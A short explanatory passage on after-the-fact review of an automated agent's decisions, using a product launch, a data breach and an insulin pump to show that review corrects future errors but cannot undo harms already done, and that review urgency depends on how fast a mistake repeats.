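Reviewing a launch afterwards can improve the next one, because people can correct the agent's limits and see which announced surges never came. It can't help customers who were blocked while the console sold out, or recover personal data that an attacker has copied. Similarly, a clinic can't take back an insulin dose by reviewing the pump's records.

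How soon a review is needed depends on how quickly a mistake can repeat. The shop can correct a bad launch limit any time before the next launch, but a faulty blocking rule may lock out more customers every minute until someone finds it.
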